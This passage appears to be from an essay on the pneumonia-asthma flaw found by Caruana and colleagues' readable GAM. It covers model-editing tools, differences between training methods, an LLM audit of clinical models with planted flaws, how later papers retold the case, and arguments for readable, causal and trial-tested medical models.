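GAM Changer implements the 2015 proposal as a program that displays a GAM's curves and lets users drag, flatten or delete parts of them. It shows how each edit affects accuracy, lists the features most closely related to the affected patients, and keeps a history of edits so users can undo them. The 2021 prototype included a hypothetical example of repairing the pneumonia model. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) carried out the edits with a physician on their team.

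The team gave patients over 100 the same score as slightly younger ones. This edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000 and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the edited model predicted that two patients who had survived would die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. A second edit smoothed the jump at age 86, where the predicted risk rose by almost five percentage points in a single year of age. The team worried that patients just under 86 might miss out on care.

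"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" removes the protective effect of asthma. In the prototype's example, this moves the score from −0.2 to 0. The paper calls the change conservative because the correct score might be positive. If an editor changes only the bar for patients with asthma, as in that example, patients without asthma keep a small positive score, so the model still rates asthma as very slightly protective.

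The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether these edits were right. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, where the asthma pattern holds, so a good repair may well lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is how an edited model performs in its intended use. They planned such a study at a large hospital, using a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

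That sepsis model, trained on data from 26,564 children, shows how much an edit depends on the editor's values. Its risk curve dipped slightly at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip, preferring false alarms to missed cases. The authors say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

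People editing a model can also disagree about what a curve means. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The participants rated it 7 out of 7 for enjoyment and 6.1 for ease of use, but they disagreed about a suggestion to raise the score of applicants with very little debt. Five of the seven thought the low score made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised it anyway, one because a model should not lower people's scores for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant preferred retraining to editing by hand, and another worried that users could add any relationship they liked.

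The study was small, and its participants all came from an online board for users of the software. It tested whether people could use the tool and did not measure whether their edits made the model safer. Still, the disagreement is a problem for the 2015 proposal, which relies on experts recognizing bad patterns.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

The curve an expert reviews may also depend on the training method. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets, including the pneumonia data. On pneumonia, the EBM and FLAM, a method that favors flat curves with few jumps, each had an AUC of 0.853, and a spline GAM had 0.852. These differences are too small to show which method's curves are best.

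The researchers tested which methods recover the right shapes by keeping the real patients' features but replacing their outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. They used five kinds of curves, scored each method on each kind from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and kept its lowest score. On the pneumonia data, FLAM scored 64, the EBM 40 and splines 4. A model can therefore predict well and still mislead a doctor about how risk changes with a feature.

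Tree-based methods such as the EBM were good at revealing odd, sudden changes in risk. In intensive-care records, risk dropped suddenly where one measure of blood oxygen was exactly 332. This was the average value, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement, who tended to be healthier. The EBM also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attributed these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively once their blood pressure passes a threshold, an explanation much like the one for asthma.

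At least some of the dips in the blood pressure curve may come from the training method or the distribution of patients rather than from treatment. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the tree-based methods produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Before editing a strange bump, it would be sensible to train a different kind of GAM and see whether the bump is still there.

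### Using language models to find the patterns

The amount of reading is a serious obstacle when a model has thousands of terms, and language models could help with it. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes giving GPT-4 one GAM graph at a time, so that even a model with hundreds of features fits within its input limit. In the pneumonia model, GPT-4 flagged a surprising fall in risk at high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and noted that the estimates there were very uncertain. The fall could be noise, or it could be another treatment effect if many of these patients were on dialysis and already under close care.

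In November 2026, Liu and Yang published a much stricter test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models, including EBMs and neural networks, on data from a large stroke trial, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some flaws made the model treat a known risk factor as protective, similar to the asthma problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the models without being told that there were planted flaws, and it could only send them invented patients and examine the predictions.

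GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. This weakens the case that a model must be readable before anyone can find a dangerous pattern in it, at least for these kinds of flaws. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance. Most of those were real but small steps in the model's predictions, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, but only 11% also appeared in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of features.

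Checking a surprising pattern against data from later patients is a good way to rule out noise, but the asthma pattern would still appear in that data as long as asthmatic patients kept getting the same care.

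## How the paper has been cited and what others concluded from it

The index Scinapse lists 830 citations of the paper by Caruana and colleagues, while Richard A. Caruana's profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com lists 1,175. Neither page dates its count, so the numbers may differ because they come from different times, or because citation indexes cover different publications. Paper Digest, which ranks conference papers by influence, placed the paper second among the KDD papers of 2015 in its March 2026 edition.

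The profile lists far fewer citations for the related work: 371 and 333 for the 2012 and 2013 papers that developed the method, 222 for the 1997 comparison of pneumonia models, and 56 for the 2005 study. The 2015 paper has more than three times as many citations as either methods paper, so many people probably cite it for the asthma story. Most of them would then know the 1990s project only secondhand.

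Writers in medicine, machine learning for health, and statistics retell that story, each to make a different point. A survey of research on hospital readmission cites the paper for its model instead.

### What changed in the retelling

Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, write that Caruana and colleagues "checked the data" and concluded that better care probably explained asthmatic patients' low risk. The 2015 paper reports no such check, and the data could not have allowed one because they had no treatment variables. Weld and Bansal also write that the model would underestimate the risk for an asthmatic patient who had never been treated for asthma, whereas the 2015 paper describes a danger to any asthmatic patient whom the hospital sends home.

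They also suggest that patients over 100 might get more aggressive care, which would explain why the age curve drops there. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably noise, and had warned that people would be tempted to infer causes from the curves because they are so easy to read.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, write that all the asthmatic patients received aggressive care, but the 2015 paper says "usually". The difference matters to anyone hoping to solve the problem with better records, because a study that recorded treatment could compare asthmatic patients under aggressive and ordinary care only if some of them received ordinary care.

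Murdoch and colleagues also give the outcome as death within 60 days, a limit the 2015 paper does not mention. They say the readable GA2M let the researchers find the asthma error, but a rule learner had found it about twenty years earlier. The lung disease and chest pain patterns would have been better examples, because the GA2M revealed those for the first time.

Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, describe the paper's two studies as a single "readmission prediction for pneumonia case study". The studies used separate models, one predicting death among pneumonia patients and the other predicting readmission for patients with any illness. Wang and Zhu also write that adding pairs of features improves both accuracy and interpretability, but the pairs are shown as heat maps, which make a model harder to read than one with only curves.

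Of these retellings, *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, 2017), published in the medical journal JAMA, comes closest to describing a model in use. It presents a decision-support system that "suggested" treating asthmatic patients as lower risk, in a setting where predictions guided the choice between inpatient and outpatient care for 14,199 people. In fact, hospitals had admitted all of those people years earlier, without any model. The commentary correctly credits a model with explicit rules for exposing the problem, and none of the retellings claims that the neural network revealed it.

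### The missing death rates

Cabitza and colleagues also report death rates that are missing from the 2015 paper, and they thank Caruana for sharing unpublished results. Of the asthmatic patients, 5.4% died, compared with 11.3% of the others. Since 10.86% of all patients died, these rates imply that 7 or 8% of the patients, roughly 1,000 people, had asthma. With that many patients, the gap in death rates is far too large to be chance.

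The gap between the two groups is about 0.8 in log odds. The asthma score in the GAM Changer example was only −0.2, so other features seem to account for most of the difference, as one would expect if the asthmatic patients were younger or less ill when they arrived. This does not rule out the doctors' explanation, because the model may have attributed part of the benefit of better care to correlated features.

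### The case for readable models

Caruana concluded that people should not use a medical model they cannot read. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) described a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it was not safe to use because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. In the same slides, he wrote that the neural network had "probably" learned the asthma rule, whereas the 2015 paper uses "certainly". He titled a 2018 talk *Friends don’t let friends deploy black-box models*.

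In a 2024 interview, Caruana went further and said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong. By "wrong" he meant patterns that are true in the data but misleading for the model's intended use. The pneumonia model has six such patterns if those for asthma, lung disease, chest pain, heart disease, unmeasured blood urea nitrogen and the dip after age 100 are all misleading. But he gave no count for other models, so his claim about every model is better read as his judgement after inspecting many of them.

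The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a different argument, which applies even to people who care only about accuracy. She told AIhub that the data in many high-stakes problems, including many in health care, are too noisy to support a complicated model. On a project with power engineers, she first used black-box models and suggested repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could read them and help her fix the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

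Her claim about accuracy has held up for some health data but not on general benchmarks of tabular data. Her point about finding errors in the data does not depend on how models rank on accuracy, and the strange heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model illustrates it well.

A common alternative is to keep the black box and add a program that explains its predictions afterwards. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes Rudin and Boris Babic as critics of this approach because some popular explanation methods have failed basic tests of whether they reflect what the model does. Grote also favors models that people can read, but he doubts that very simple ones are feasible for many medical tasks. He sees more promise in neural networks with some readable parts, such as one for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare cases.

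The main weakness of relying on readers is that they notice only what conflicts with their knowledge. Doctors objected to the asthma pattern because they already believed asthma was dangerous. If good care had hidden the danger of a condition they had no firm opinion about, they might have accepted the curve or even taken it for a discovery. Such patterns can now also be found without reading the model, since GPT-6 Astra found most of the planted flaws in the stroke models just by querying them.

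### The case for causal models

Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, use the case to argue that medicine needs models of cause and effect, which can predict what each possible treatment would do. They suggest that a model with an added variable for the level of care might find that asthma raises the risk of death. (Their summary has a slip of its own, "death from asthma" in place of death from pneumonia.)

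Invented numbers show how the direction could reverse:

| Invented patients | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on an ordinary ward | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Without asthma | 4 of 100 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

Asthmatic patients do worse than other patients who receive the same kind of care, but they do better overall because most of them are in intensive care. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

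This remedy is hard to use when a doctor is deciding whether to admit someone, because nobody knows yet what care the patient will get. The doctor could enter each option in turn and compare the predictions, but the model would need records of similar patients who stayed at home, and none of the 14,199 patients did.

In the invented table, doctors also choose intensive care without regard to how ill a patient is. In practice they send the sickest patients there, so a model might learn that intensive care raises the risk of death. To correct for this, researchers must assume they have recorded everything that influenced the doctors' choice. Ghassemi and colleagues acknowledge that causal methods need strong assumptions of this kind, which researchers cannot check by collecting more data.

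To avoid the timing problem, Weld and Bansal propose a variable for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, which a doctor would know at admission. But this variable accounts only for the benefit of earlier care. If intensive care saved the asthmatic patients, the model would still rate an asthmatic patient who had recently seen a specialist as low risk, and the hospital might send that patient home.

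Weld and Bansal classify the asthma case as a problem of inadequate features. They have a separate category for AI systems with the wrong objective, illustrated by an imagined factory that kills people to make more paperclips. The asthma case arguably belongs in both. The model was good at its assigned task of predicting death under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know patients' risk if they were sent home. Adding features would not help much unless the model also predicted a different outcome.

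The same problem affects readmission. Wang and Zhu describe research on the US program that penalizes hospitals for high readmission rates. Under the program, hospitals became less likely to readmit recently discharged patients who returned to the emergency department. A model trained on records from these hospitals would partly predict how reluctant a hospital is to admit people, so a low score would not necessarily mean that a patient was well.

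Advocates of editing GA2Ms and advocates of causal modeling disagree less than they appear to. Caruana and colleagues wrote that causal analysis would be "tremendously useful" but difficult, and that randomizing patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical. Without such data, someone has to supply the missing knowledge about treatment, either by redrawing a curve in a GA2M or by stating assumptions in a causal model. Both methods depend on whether the doctors were right about why asthmatic patients survived.

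### The case for testing in use

A third group puts proven benefit ahead of explanation. According to Grote, the philosopher Alex London and others think medicine should judge a prediction model by the same standard as any other intervention. Doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to help, even when nobody fully understands how they work, so a model that reliably improves care should be just as acceptable, even if nobody can interpret it.

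Grote replies that trial results for models are less likely than those for drugs to carry over to new settings. A model may fail at a hospital that labels its data differently, treats different kinds of patients or uses different cameras. He cites models that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. Testing at another hospital can expose that kind of error, but it would probably not expose the asthma pattern if that hospital treated asthmatic patients the same way.

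*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm patients and still rank them well after a hospital starts using it, so measuring how well it ranks them isn't enough to show that it is safe. Suppose a group of patients has often gone without an effective treatment. A model will correctly predict poor outcomes for them. If doctors then reserve the treatment for patients with good prospects, more of the group will die, and the predictions will look even more accurate.

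The asthma model would do the opposite, as a comparison of two invented hospitals shows. The first hospital uses the earlier invented numbers, sending 1,000 asthmatic patients home and admitting 1,000 others. The second hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients. Half of one group used to get a treatment that cuts their risk of death from 40% to 20%, but now none do. The other group still gets the treatment, and 15% of them die.

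| Invented hospital | Deaths before the model | Deaths after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends asthmatic patients home | 23 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Withholds treatment from the first group | 450 | 550 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

At the first hospital, the fall in AUC would reveal the problem, but only after patients had died. At the second, AUC rises even though 100 more people die. Testing a model in use therefore requires comparing patients' outcomes with those under usual care, as Cabitza and colleagues recommend.

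Even a good trial could miss harm to a small group. If a trial assigned 1,000 low-risk patients to usual care and 1,000 to care guided by the model, about 75 patients in each group would have asthma. On the invented death rates, sending the 75 in the model-guided group home would cause about four extra deaths, on top of roughly 14 that would happen anyway. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the trial might not reveal the harm. Someone who had seen the asthma curve beforehand would know to count patients with asthma separately, or to keep them out of the trial until the curve was fixed.

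In the 2024 interview, Caruana called for some of this testing. He said that a model in use should come with documentation, like that for a new drug or medical procedure, of how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses problems and whether it makes a difference. He also said that many doctors never want to look at the model and would prefer something like a traffic light, so the people who read its curves would mostly be those who build and vet it.
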